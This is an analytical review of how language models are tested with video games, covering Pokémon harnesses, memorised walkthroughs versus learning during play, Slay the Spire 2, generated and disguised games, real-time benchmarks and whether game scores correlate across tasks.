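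o3 produced both the best and the worst play. It once walked straight to the stairs in the opening bedroom, which no other model managed, and it remembered the opening of the game well enough to reach the choice of a first Pokémon about as fast as possible. Then it got the position of the three Poké Balls wrong by two tiles and spent hundreds of actions searching beside them. Its good memory for context made this worse, because it kept remembering the mistake. Claude was more likely to stop and say that its earlier claims were nonsense.

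These were a few partial runs, judged by eye, and no model got far into the game. The harness also differed slightly between models. Gemini didn't consistently process the screenshot until the text was joined into one block, and o3 often ignored information in tool results, so the author moved it into a separate message. Without these changes, the format would have put two of the three models at a disadvantage, so a shared harness can still favour the model its author built it around.

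The Gemini project later ran a larger comparison, which Zhang describes in *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*. Both models played Crystal in his harness. By Quantum Zeitgeist's account, Gemini 3 Pro finished the game, including its hidden final opponent, in 17 days using 1.88 billion tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro had four of the sixteen badges by then. The outlet repeats a projection that the older model would have needed 69 days, which assumes a constant pace. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 100,000 steps without progress are a good reason to doubt that assumption. Each model had only one run, but the gap is too wide to be luck, and the harness can't explain it, except where Gemini 3 Pro improved its own tools.

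*SpeedrunBench* (October 2026) measures progress in frames, the individual images the game draws. On Pokémon Blue, Claude Opus 5 reached the first badge in 160,021 frames, GPT-5.6 Sol in 283,474 and Grok 4.6 in 477,140. The human record is about 40,435. At the Game Boy's roughly 60 frames a second, that is about 45 minutes of play for Opus 5 and 11 for the record holder. Kimi K3 got no further than the scene where the player receives the Pokédex. If the benchmark had recorded only whether a model won the badge, the first three would have tied. Frames are also a much better unit than steps, because a model can't lower its frame count by packing more button presses into one step.

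### The PokéAgent Challenge

Karten and colleagues turned the comparison into a competition, held in 2025 at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. In its Speedrunning Track, programs played Pokémon Emerald up to the first gym leader, passing fifteen milestones on the way. Unlike on the streams, the game kept running while the model generated an answer, so slow answers made the run longer.

To separate the harness's effect from the model's, the organisers describe every system by five things: the information it gets about the game, its tools, its memory, how it gets feedback on its own play, and whether anyone trained the model for the task. They then keep the harness fixed while changing the model, or the other way round. Their own harness used a main agent that called path-finding software, a memory store, and further copies of the model for battles, gym puzzles, getting unstuck, and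 checking whether a goal was complete.

| Player | Time to beat the first gym leader |
|---|---|
| Best human speedrunner | 18 minutes |
| Heatz, competition winner, with a specially trained network | 40 minutes |
| Average human | 1 hour 22 minutes |
| Best entry using a language model without such training | 1 hour 29 minutes |
| Gemini 3 Flash in the organisers' harness (mean) | About 2 hours 24 minutes |
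| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the organisers' harness (range) | 6 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours 45 minutes |

With no harness, frontier models made essentially no progress. They wandered, repeated failed actions, or got stuck in dialogue. The organisers also gave game tools to three programming harnesses, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. These lost track of their progress, although the same models did well in the organisers' harness. The choice of harness could therefore determine whether a run finished, while switching models within a good harness changed the completion time by a factor of about three to nine. The models' speed explains part of that difference in time, because the clock kept running while they thought. Karten and colleagues accept that their results measure model and harness together, and that differences between models don't reflect raw ability alone.

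The paper's five-part scheme is useful, but its account of the rival harnesses is less reliable. It describes the public streams as simple loops of observing and acting, with no explicit mechanism for a model to evaluate its own decisions, and says they later adopted self-reflection features that PokéAgent had introduced. But a *Gemini Plays Pokemon* page archived on June 12, 2025, before the competition opened in July, describes Guidance Gemini, and viewers of the Claude stream were writing about Critic Claude in the stream's first weeks.

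One entry shows how much an author can put into a harness without reading any hidden data. The team Deepest used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and older model, and let it plan routes only over tiles that it had seen during play. But the team also wrote a guidebook, which told the model where to go and which first Pokémon would beat the gym leader, and included pictures of buildings that are hard to tell apart. Deepest finished in 649 steps, the fewest of any team. By the usual measures of map and memory data this was an austere harness, yet it included the solution to much of the game's opening. (More information was not always better. When the organisers gave their own agent access to Pokémon wikis, it sometimes applied advice for the wrong version of the game, so they took the access away.)

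In the competition's other track, programs fought Pokémon battles against each other. Specially trained networks and search programs easily beat the language models. The organisers then compared 16 language models' battle results with their scores on 49 ordinary tests, and concluded that battling measures something nearly independent of what those tests measure. That conclusion seems too strong. The average correlation was weak, at 0.45, but the highest was 0.77, which most researchers would call fairly strong. However, the highest of 49 correlations across only 16 models will be high partly by chance. The models also all played through a harness. The results still suggest that a high score on ordinary tests doesn't guarantee playing well.

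Their conclusion that a harness is "a prerequisite for any progress" dates from March 2026. Three months later, Fable 5 finished a Pokémon game with very little help. The two results don't quite contradict each other, because Fable 5 played a different game, and the models with no harness lacked a way to carry information forward, which a player needs over thousands of turns. But maps and path-finders, at least, are no longer necessary.

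### Whose ability a harness measures

*Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* argued that Pokémon can be a good test of language models only if they play it mostly by themselves, without specialised tools. qingze similarly argues that a run with a thick harness measures the engineer and the model together. The Gemini runs partly support this. A summary of the later project *Continual Harness* credits the victories on Blue, Crystal and a hard version of Yellow to repeated refinement of the harness with a human in the loop. Some viewers concluded more broadly that people will make AI useful by removing one narrow obstacle after another, and that this will not produce general ability.

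The race on Crystal is a problem for the strong form of this view, that a run with a harness tests only the harness's author. Zhang wrote the harness for both models, so they should have done about equally well, but one finished while the other had a quarter of the badges. A good harness makes it hard to say how much credit a model deserves for finishing, but it can still show which of two models is better.

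Defenders of harnesses point to what a bare model lacks. The viewer who reported on Opus 4.5's run compared Claude to a person who cannot form new memories and relies on written notes. A commenter thought that leaving out a good harness might be like testing someone with parts of their brain switched off, and argued that nobody will use these models without one. Another commenter pointed out that people sit law exams and driving tests with very little help, even though lawyers have colleagues. That is an argument against helper agents and walkthroughs, but not against memory, since exam candidates can remember the first half of an exam during the second. OpenAI similarly objects to testing its models without their earlier reasoning or summaries of long histories, since it trains and sells them with both.

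Taking memory tools away can also hide differences between models, because a test without them can't measure how well a model keeps useful notes. When Anthropic had its models play the card game Slay the Spire, access to a file of notes improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's.

The two positions are mostly about different kinds of help. One commenter suggested, as a rule of thumb, that advice is generic enough if it would help with several different games. Notes, summaries and a zoom tool pass easily, and the reminder about Surf fails. Minimaps are harder to classify because they would help in many games, but someone has to find each game's map data and convert it into something the model can read. Nobody will have done that for an unfamiliar job, so a test of whether success would carry over to such a job should leave out the minimap but keep the notes.

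*Continual Harness* tries to avoid the problem by having the model build the help. The model starts with a minimal interface to Emerald or Red, and an automatic process rewrites the prompt, helper agents, stored skills and memory during play, without restarting the game. The project compares this setup with a bare harness and with one that experts built by hand, which includes path-finding, a chart of which types beat which, and a list of objectives. Any gain over the bare harness would be hard to attribute to an engineer's knowledge of Pokémon, though the model could still use its own knowledge of the game.

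Among the full playthroughs, those by Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol come closest to the right conditions but are the least documented. Anthropic published no code, step count, cost or number of attempts, as qingze points out, so outsiders can't check what "minimal" meant or whether Fable 5 succeeded on its first try. A vision-only harness also controls only what reaches the model during play. FireRed follows almost the same story as Red, so a model that has read a walkthrough of either game can still draw on it.

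## Separating remembered walkthroughs from learning during play

Models playing Pokémon often know things the game has not yet shown them, and viewers of the Claude and Gemini streams saw both models use such memorised facts. Later versions of Claude mentioned the rough positions of dungeon exits, where to find certain moves, and which floor of Silph Co. has the key. One remembered fact may have decided the early race between the streams. A long-time viewer thinks Gemini got further because it remembered that the player leaves Cerulean City by cutting down a tree on the east side. Claude seemed unable to see that tree, while Gemini may have known to look for it. The same viewer found little sign that the models remembered how to solve individual puzzles, which fits how long Claude spent in the Cinnabar Mansion and Victory Road.

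### Fable 5 in two famous games and an obscure one

The most detailed evidence comes from Qingze Hu, who blogs as qingze. In July 2026, Hu repeated the opening of Anthropic's vision-only FireRed run, then had the same model, Claude Fable 5, play Pokémon Sapphire and a fan-made game about Team Rocket, the criminals of the series. Hu worked alone and ran each game only once, but published full logs. On each turn the model saw only a screenshot and its own notes. It summarised its history every 20 turns, and each run stopped after 2,000 turns.

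| | FireRed | Sapphire | Team Rocket game |
|---|---|---|---|
| First badge | Turn 1,785 | About turn 1,110 | None |
| Position at turn 2,000 | On the road after the first gym | Facing the second gym leader | Middle of the prologue's first mission |
| Cost | $73.50 | $93.87 | $113.44 |
| Time | 6 hours 45 minutes | 7 hours 11 minutes | 8 hours 43 minutes |

At turn 78 of FireRed, just after picking its first Pokémon, Fable 5 wrote a plan in its notes. Its rival would pick Charmander and start a battle. The model would then go north to Viridian City, get "Oak's Parcel" from the shop, and take it back to Professor Oak in return for a Pokédex. The parcel did not appear in the game until turn 219. The Charmander prediction is weak evidence of a memorised script, because anyone who knows the series expects the rival to choose the Pokémon with the advantage. But nobody could guess the parcel. Hu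 was also using a Chinese translation, yet the model's notes and reasoning repeatedly used the English place names, including "Viridian" 304 times.

In the prompt, Hu had told Fable 5 not to rely on remembered knowledge of Pokémon. The model arguably complied, since it waited for the screen to confirm what it expected. Hu doubts that a stricter ban could work, because even recognising a health bar takes prior knowledge.

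Hu thinks knowing the map mattered more than knowing the plot. *Kimi K3 Plays Pokémon FireRed with Vision Alone* describes a run by a much cheaper model from another company, with the same harness and translation. Kimi K3 also predicted that a shop clerk would hand over the parcel, but after 1,999 actions it was only midway through Viridian Forest, which Fable 5 had reached by about action 700. Hu attributes the delay to K3 remembering the outline of the story but having to discover the map by trial and error. That may be right, but K3 also wasted a few hundred actions after it overwrote its notes and forgot that it had already delivered the parcel, and it is probably a weaker player in general.

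Hu also tried Fable 5 on Pokémon Crystal, again in Chinese. It correctly identified which city to go to and what errand to run there, but failed to cross the first route in three attempts totaling 763 turns. Hu concludes that Fable 5 plays fluently only where its memory is detailed, since its vision was the same in both games. However, Crystal is older and has coarser graphics, so vision could still explain part of the difference.

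In Sapphire the model predicted the plot just as confidently, according to Hu's *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only*. At turn 298 its notes gave the route to the first gym and the type of Pokémon it would face there. Before the gym battle it had also written down the errands that follow, including delivering a letter and taking a boat. It mistook the game for Ruby, the sister game with different villains, from start to finish. It wrote "Team Aqua/Magma" to cover both possibilities, but never checked the screen to see which game it was.

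Fable 5 won its first badge in far fewer turns in Sapphire than in FireRed, but this is weak evidence about the model because Hu had changed the harness. Hu explains in *Further Optimizing the Vision-Only Harness* that the old note-taking rule was still doing some of the model's work. The new rule let the model decide what to write down. Hu also removed some advice to keep button sequences short, and Fable 5's average rose from 3.34 presses per turn to 4.26. At those averages, the first badge took roughly 6,000 presses in FireRed and 4,700 in Sapphire, a much smaller proportional difference than in turns.

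### What the fan-made game changed

The third game was Pokémon Edición Team Rocket, a Spanish fan-made game that Hu's *The Brave Wanderer* dates to January 2026. Hu estimates that Fable 5 got as far as a person would in 40 to 60 minutes, compared with two and a half to three hours in FireRed. Hu also reports a tenfold gap in the share of the main story completed, but that is largely because the fan game is much longer.

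Fable 5's logs from this game show far more wandering. The word "blocked" appears 905 times, compared with 264 in FireRed, and the model noted repeated dialogue 34 times, compared with 6. At turn 456 it stood in front of a building it thought looked like a Pokémon Center, then walked on. At turn 1,570 it noted that it had to find a chef at the Pokémon Center, but it went back to the Team Rocket base. At turn 1,968 it was still guessing where the Pokémon Center was.

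The model did learn some things during play. After losing to another recruit, it wrote a plan for the rematch, trained its team, and won. It worked out which colour of water it could cross, and near the end it was drawing a map in its own text notation. Only 11% of the frames were repeats, compared with 8% in FireRed, so the model wasn't just returning to the same places. Hu concludes that it understood the story and managed its notes well enough, but couldn't turn what it saw into a map of the area.

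Hu describes the harness as the same, but Fable 5 probably played the Team Rocket game in a newer version. The Sapphire post, written after the harness changes, names a fan-made game as the next experiment. Sapphire would then be the better comparison. Against Sapphire, the gap in progress is even wider, but the Team Rocket run cost 21% more instead of 54% more.

Hu acknowledges that the maps also differ in difficulty. The fan game starts the player in a warehouse maze, while FireRed starts in a tiny town. The maze is reused from the original FireRed, where it is the Rocket Warehouse that players normally raid late in the game, and Fable 5 remembered that the original had doors with passwords. Hu assumes that the training data contains almost nothing about the fan game, but Spanish fans have published at least some descriptions of it. Hu reports no prediction for the fan game as specific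 as the one about the parcel, which suggests that the assumption is roughly right.

The bigger limitation is that the fan game keeps Pokémon's general rules. Fable 5 knew how battles, healing and catching worked before it started. The run therefore shows how a model plays without knowing the map and story, but not how it would cope if the rules were new as well. Hu's claim that any special training on Pokémon would not have transferred at all to this game also goes too far, because the rules were shared and the model handled the battles and menus competently.

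Hu plans a better experiment, in which a model plays the official FireRed with its geography secretly rearranged. The graphics, rules and probably the difficulty would stay about the same, but remembered directions would be wrong.

### Slay the Spire 2 and its famous predecessor

A model's training data can't include walkthroughs of a game that came out after the data ends. Slay the Spire 2, which came out in March 2026, is a card game in which the player builds a deck while fighting up through a series of floors and starts over after dying. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-5.6 Sol* lists the model's knowledge cutoff as February 16, 2026. OpenAI reports that Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI, showed GPT-5.6 Sol beating one of the game's randomised daily challenges through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

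The cutoff helps less than it might, because it falls only weeks before the release and studios usually show a game's new content in advance. OpenAI also describes only one win and doesn't give the difficulty level or the number of attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol has also beaten the first Slay the Spire, so this kind of game was not new to it.

Winning is still hard. *AgenticSTS* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites the game developer's report that players win 16% of runs at the lowest difficulty, and a public test in which five model configurations won no games. In the paper's own harness, which can supply the rules for cards and enemies as text, Gemini 3.1 Pro won 3 of 10 games without strategy guides and 6 of 10 with them. Cheng and colleagues note that ten games per condition are too few to show that the guides helped. The same model played five games in each of two other public harnesses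 and won none. A daily challenge may be easier or harder than these ordinary runs, so we can't tell from these figures exactly how good Mollick's result was.

General knowledge isn't necessary for winning, either. Chen and Xie (2026), in *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts*, trained small networks only on this game, and they won 80.2% of games at the lowest difficulty. This illustrates Chollet's point that skill can come from practice. The GPT-5.6 Sol win is interesting because the model presumably hadn't practiced this game, though its training data may have included plenty of writing about the previous one.

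*Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2*, an account of an evening's play soon after the game's release, gives the best clue to how much knowledge of the first game helps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and then Opus 4.6 played four games as the Necrobinder, a new character, and never beat the first boss. The Necrobinder has a skeletal companion that absorbs damage and adds to one of her attacks. The game data included a plain English explanation of this on every turn, but Claude never built its strategy around the companion. Opus then played the Ironclad, a character from the first game, and got well into the second act. There it met a new boss with a countdown, which Claude could delay by playing a card. Claude decided not to play the card, to see what would happen when the countdown reached zero, and died.

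This is suggestive, but the two characters differ in more than familiarity. The Ironclad is simpler, Opus played those games without Sonnet, and the harness carried over notes from earlier runs. Knowledge of the predecessor didn't always help, either. Claude repeatedly refused new cards to keep its deck lean, which is sensible late in a run but bad at the start, when the deck is weak.

Written advice seems to help less in this game than in Pokémon. In *DemoEvolve*, Che, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a coding model repeatedly rewrite the harness around an unchanged player model. In test runs, the player reached floor 18.2 on average with the original harness, 23.2 when the coding model learned from the player's own attempts, and 24.8 when it could also look up guides online. Replacing the guides with recordings of people playing raised the average to 28.8. Judging by the success rates, there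 were only about six test runs per condition, so the small gain from guides could be luck. A small gain would make sense, though, because the cards and the route change each time, so a guide can offer principles but not the step-by-step instructions of a Pokémon walkthrough. GPT-5.6 Sol still had to work out how to apply whatever it remembered from the first game.

### Games that a model writes for the test

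To minimize overlap with existing games, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, had a model invent new ones. For their benchmark, gg-bench, OpenAI's o1 wrote rulebooks for 1,000 two-player games, along with the code to run them. The researchers then trained a small network on each game by having it play against itself. They discarded games that crashed or never ended, and kept the 126 in which one saved version of the network beat another more than 80% of the time. The weaker version became the opponent, which guaranteed that a better strategy existed.

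Each language model played every game 30 times. It received the rules, the current position and a list of legal moves.

| Model | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.5% |
| o3-mini | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32.5% |
| o1 | 36.3% |

The last three are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Recall can't easily explain their lead, because none of the models could have read about these games. A much more likely explanation is that training to reason about other things also helped them play. There is no clear sign that o1 had an advantage in games it wrote itself, because its lead over DeepSeek-R1 is smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

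The rulebooks are new, but they reuse many familiar ideas. In one game, spells beat each other as in rock-paper-scissors. In another, players take digits from either end of a row, a common exercise in programming courses. Models are also given the rules, so the benchmark tests whether they can use rules rather than discover them. The 126 games have been public since May 2025, so newer models may have trained on them. However, Verma and colleagues released the code for making more, so a tester could generate a new set after each model is finished.

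### Known games in disguise

Disguising a known game takes less work, but models can often still recognise it. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) replaced the X and O of tic-tac-toe with B and W and left out the game's name. Each model played 100 games under each description of the rules. The models played about as well as before, though harder descriptions made them reason for longer. The paper takes the steady scores as a sign that the models weren't relying only on memorised positions. But the models often worked out which game it was. A model that recognises the game can translate the position back and use whatever it remembers, so steady scores can't rule out recall.

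Renaming has hurt weaker models more. In BlocksWorld, a planning task, the model rearranges stacks of blocks. Mystery BlocksWorld replaces the task's familiar words with strange ones. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models trained only to follow instructions drop to near-zero accuracy on this version. The paper proposes that reasoning models instead develop new meanings for the strange words as they work. If so, renaming only stops models that depend on the familiar words and can't translate the new ones.

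Altered rules are harder for a model to see through, though the results depend on the alteration. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) asked models to work out the position after a series of moves in known games and variants of them. On the stricter of two measures, and with the games' descriptions disguised, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.85 on checkers, 0.70 when captures were compulsory, and 0.10 on a smaller board. A smaller board should be easier for a player that applies the rules, so Gemini may have recognised checkers through the disguise and assumed the usual board. But GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored slightly higher on the small board (0.30) than on the full-sized one (0.25).

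In the puzzle game Baba Is You, players solve levels mainly by changing the rules, which they do by pushing around the words that state them. *Baba is LLM* (van Wetten, Plaat and van Duijn, 2025) found that larger models, particularly GPT-4o, did better than small ones, but that even the best had difficulty with rule changes. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol has since beaten the first stages. This is real progress, but the levels are years old and well documented, so the result doesn't rule out recall.

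Riddles provide the clearest demonstration of how to detect recall. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) gave nine models genuine riddles and matched questions that sound like riddles but have no trick. The models looked for a trick in about half of the fake riddles. The more thoroughly a model had memorised a riddle, the better its odds of answering it correctly (an odds ratio of 1.43) and the worse its odds on the matched fake (0.76). If a model were reasoning from scratch, having memorised the original would not make it worse at the fake. Hu's rearranged FireRed could reveal the same pattern if the models that remember Kanto best also got the most lost.

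*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) treats familiarity as a matter of degree. Chess has enormous public records, so researchers can estimate how much relevant material a company's private training data is likely to contain. They could then measure how quickly a model's play worsens as positions become rarer. This is more realistic than sorting games into known and unknown, but few video games have good enough records for it.

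### How well each design excludes recall

The table ranks the designs from most to least effective.

| Design | What it removes | What it still lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Games generated after the model's training ends | All text about the game itself | Ideas borrowed from known games; usually the rules, which the tester supplies |
| A commercial game released after the cutoff, played with a new character | Walkthroughs and players' discussions | Previews, strategy from the predecessor, and web searches if the harness allows them |
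| An obscure fan-made game in a known series | Most knowledge of the map and story | The series' rules, reused maps, and some fan descriptions |
| A famous game with an altered map or rules | Knowledge of the altered parts | Everything the tester left alone |
| A famous game with new names | Direct matches to familiar words | The whole game, once the model recognises it |
| An instruction not to use memory | Nothing reliably | Everything |

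Altered versions of famous games rank low here but may be the most informative. The original game is a baseline of similar difficulty, so a drop in performance is easier to interpret than a poor result in an entirely new game. Generated games are better for testing what a model can do when it has nothing to remember, provided the tester also withholds the rules, as ARC-AGI-3 does.

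## Benchmarks assembled from many existing games

Changing a game can show whether a model remembered it, but a good result in one game still doesn't show how well the same model would do in another. *AtariBench* (2026) had general-purpose models play 20 Atari games, with ten 30-second runs per game. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 had the best average ranks. For 16 of the games, *AtariBench* also tested programs trained with reinforcement learning on that game alone, and these came first in 14. A test using only one of those games would therefore usually rank the specialist program above Gemini, even though the program had never learned to play any of the others.

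A benchmark with many games tests every model on all of them under the same protocol. This gives an average score and shows whether models that do well in one game also do well in the others.

A high average can hide low scores in most games. If a model scores 900% of the human level in one game and 10% in each of nine others, its ordinary average is 99%, but its geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores' product, is only 16%. *AI GameStore* (2026), which compares models with people across a suite of games, reports the geometric mean because a few extreme scores can dominate an ordinary average. In most of the games where models made any progress, they reached 10% to 30% of the human level and took 12 to 18 times as long.

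### Four benchmarks

*BALROG* (2024) collects six existing reinforcement learning environments, from simple tasks in a grid of rooms to NetHack, a dungeon game that can last thousands of turns. *VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) uses commercial games from the 1990s, three of which are secret. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) has six well-known games and a harness that testers can switch on or off. *GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has 34 browser games with 170 tasks.

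| Benchmark | Input | Help | Measure | Best result in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BALROG* | Text, or text and images | List of valid actions, instructions for each environment | Progress from 0 to 100 | Decent on the easier games, very far from solving NetHack |
| *VideoGameBench* | Raw screenshots | Controls, objectives, a notes file | Share of each game completed | 0.48% (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
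| *lmgame-Bench* | Screenshots, or the board as text | Optional perception and memory modules | Each game's own score | o3, first or joint first in five of six games with the harness |
| *GameWorld* | Screenshots | Rules, controls, recent history | Tasks completed, and partial progress | Far below human players |

The first three rows are historical results for models from 2024 and the first half of 2025. Later models have finished whole Pokémon games from screenshots.

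BALROG's text version describes the game in words, so the model doesn't have to interpret images. For example, the model reads that a key is one step to the right and two steps forward, according to the *BALROG* page from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. When the researchers added images, the models played worse. The images apparently distracted the models more than they helped, since extra information shouldn't hurt a player who can use it.

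VideoGameBench's 0.48% comes from a single checkpoint in Kirby's Dream Land. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each got 4.8% of the way through that game and scored zero in the other nine, including Pokémon Crystal, where Gemini 2.5 Pro later won four badges in Joel Zhang's harness. VideoGameBench also includes three small practice games, written to find out why the scores were so low, that test clicking, dragging and finding a way through mazes. A co-author finished all three using a version of the interface made for people, which suggests that the interface wasn't the problem. Claude clicked all ten targets and completed eight of ten mazes, but only one of ten dragging tasks. In a Zelda game, every model saw that the exit was at the bottom of the screen, then kept pressing "down" wherever the character was standing.

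lmgame-Bench separates some of these difficulties. Its perception module reads the board from the game's own data and passes it on as a text table. In Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets, this raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 1.0 to 6.0, while the memory module alone left it at 1.0. In the number puzzle 2048, memory helped Llama 4 Maverick more than the text table did. Without the harness, 40% of runs by models that accept images did no better than random play. Even o3 scored 106 in Candy Crush, slightly below the random average of 116.5, but it scored 647 with the harness. It had only one run in each condition. Still, a tester who saw only the first score might have concluded that o3 couldn't plan, when much of the problem was probably reading the board.

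### When the game doesn't wait

Players can take their time in Pokémon and Sokoban. In a racing game, the scene changes while a model thinks, so a move that takes ten seconds to choose is out of date when it arrives. VideoGameBench keeps its games running while the model thinks, and Zhang and colleagues found that models' slow responses were a major limitation.

VideoGameBench also has a Lite version, in which the game pauses for the model. The best score on Lite was 1.6%, about triple the best score on the full benchmark, because Lite averages over three games instead of ten and the best two models scored the same 4.8% on Kirby in both versions. GPT-4o improved on Kirby from zero to 4.8% in Lite, and the researchers saw every model play better between checkpoints.

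*Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) made a much better comparison by changing only the clock. Coding agents wrote 100 small games that require quick reactions. In one, the player types a code by clicking keys that keep moving. GPT-6 Astra played the same games at full difficulty under several conditions.

| Condition | Games passed by GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Normal speed | 9% |
| Normal speed, with permission to write code | 31% |
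| 64 times slower | 57% |
| Paused while the model thinks | 75% |

Most of Astra's failures at normal speed were therefore due to time pressure. For the quarter that remained when the game paused, Aggarwal and Welleck point to difficulty with reasoning about events over time and with unfamiliar controls. They also rewrote each game so that it no longer needed quick reactions. On those versions Astra passed 66% and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 57%, compared with 9% and 5% on the originals. More reasoning helped Astra mainly when it had time for it. Going from low to very high effort raised its pass rate from 58% to 66% on the rewritten games, but only from 8% to 9% on the originals.

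The 9% probably understates how a model would do in an ordinary action game. The agents that checked the games looked for shortcuts, such as a brake that stops the moving parts, and sent back any game that had one for revision. Many commercial games have such shortcuts. Astra also wrote and checked the games, which could have favoured it over Claude.

A model can answer too late because its server is slow or because it deliberates for too long. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate these causes on 20 games and 30 web tasks, such as winning a live auction. It used a live clock, a paused clock, and a clock that advances by one second for every 64 tokens the model writes, however long the server takes. At high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 completed 70% of the tasks with the paused clock, 30% with the token clock and 14% with the live clock. Gemini 3.8 Flash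 completed 70%, 34% and 24%. Faster servers would therefore recover some of the loss, but these models also think for longer than the tasks allow. The exact split depends on the rate of 64 tokens per second, which the researchers chose as roughly typical of current systems.

More reasoning can even lower a model's score on the live clock. With more reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 42% to 58% on the paused clock but fell from 16% to 8% on the live one. In the board game Gomoku, Gemini 3.8 Flash noted that it had ten seconds to move, kept rechecking coordinates, and answered after 12.5 seconds. Answering quickly isn't enough either. Jev 1.13 responds in under a second, but it succeeded in all three attempts on only 8% of the tasks.

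In the live games, people succeeded 72.0% of the time and the best model 31.7%. On the web tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52.2% of the time and people 7.3%. Tang and colleagues suggest that people did worse on the web tasks because they needed longer to read the detailed instructions. In the games, people acted about every 0.9 seconds, compared with every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds for the models. The models also received only one picture per second, so part of the human lead in games may come from seeing more.

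Writing code lets a model get around its slowness. In the game with moving keys, Astra wrote a script that found each key by matching its image and clicked on it within 200 milliseconds. *AutoPILOT* (2026) builds the same idea into a harness in which the model writes short control programs, and the last control stays active while the model thinks. In *Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?*, Tong, Zhang and Qi (2026) tested models on writing programs to play 16 games for them, and even strong models struggled.

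The script still counts as the model's work, since the model noticed that it was too slow and found a remedy. But playing through a script tests programming more than perception. Paused scores are a better measure of whether a model can work out an unfamiliar game, because a model that understands the game can still score near zero in live play. The live score matters more for a job such as operating machinery.

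### Whether the scores go together

lmgame-Bench includes a comparison of game scores with other abilities. The researchers took eight models and 20 established tests of factual knowledge, physics, mathematics, coding, visual reasoning, language and puzzles, but not of computer use. They then calculated rank correlations, which measure how similarly two tests order the models. Sokoban went strongly with mathematics and coding, Candy Crush with coding, and the courtroom game Ace Attorney with a language test. They left out Super Mario Bros. because its scores varied too much from run to run.

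The pattern is plausible, but it rests on only eight models. With so few, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Comparing five games with 20 tests gives 100 correlations, so about five would be significant even if none of the abilities were related.

The researchers also predicted how models would rank on each game from their scores in five areas. The predictions correlated with the real rankings at 0.82 to 0.93 for four games, but only at 0.30 for Super Mario and 0.25 for 2048. The high correlations are less impressive than they look, because an ordinary regression with five predictors and eight data points explains about 71% of the variation in purely random data, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.85. The paper's weights are never negative, which would make a chance fit somewhat worse, but a convincing test would have to predict the rankings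 of models that the researchers hadn't used for fitting.

The published scores of all 13 models with the harness on give a rank correlation of about 0.85 between Sokoban and Tetris, 0.72 between Sokoban and Candy Crush, and 0.55 between Sokoban and Ace Attorney. Models that were good at Sokoban tended to be good at the other two puzzle games and, to a lesser degree, at Ace Attorney, which consists mostly of reading. The correlation between Sokoban and Super Mario was only about 0.1 across the ten models that could play both.

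That last figure doesn't necessarily mean that the two games need different abilities. Luck in either game weakens the correlation, roughly according to this formula:

$$r_{\text{observed}} \approx r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_A R_B}$$

Here $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the reliabilities of the two games, meaning how well a repeat of the same test would agree with the first. If one game has a reliability of 0.9 and the other 0.4, even a perfect underlying correlation shows up as 0.6. Super Mario scores are very noisy. With the harness, GPT-4.1 averaged 2,126 points over three runs, with a standard deviation of 1,778. A different problem arises when games are too hard. Four of the 13 models scored zero in Sokoban even with the harness, so their scores can't be used to rank them against each other, and most of VideoGameBench can't be used to rank models at all.

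If a large study with reliable scores found high correlations among many unlike games, and between those games and ordinary work, it would support the idea that game results reflect a broad ability. It wouldn't prove it, because newer and larger models tend to be better at almost everything, and this could be because their developers improved each skill separately. Correlations also don't show how well models play, since models can rank in the same order in every game while all playing badly. If correlations were consistently low, each game would mostly measure skill at that game, and it would be harder to justify generalising from Pokémon to office work. The weak average correlation between Pokémon battles and ordinary tests in the PokéAgent Challenge doesn't settle whether games measure a broad ability or mostly game-specific skills.

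It would be useful to identify models that do better in a game than their general ability predicts. Epoch AI does this for the board game Earthborne Rangers by plotting each model's score against an index of its general capability. A model that scores far above the trend in one famous game, but on the trend in all the others, might have been trained specifically for that game. It might also have been lucky, so more runs would be needed before drawing conclusions.

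### Famous games and public tests

Nearly all the games in these sets are well documented, and anyone can download most of the tests. Zhang and colleagues measure progress by comparing the screen with images from YouTube walkthroughs, and they acknowledge that such material may also end up in training data. *PlaySuite* (2026), a much larger set of open-source games, has the same problem because the games' source code is public. Adding newly released games reduces the risk of contamination but doesn't remove it.

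Zhang and colleagues kept three games secret to check whether models had memorised the public games or trained on them. A model that had done so should do worse on the secret games. In 2025 every model scored zero on all three, so the comparison was uninformative. It should be more useful with current models, provided the games are still secret.

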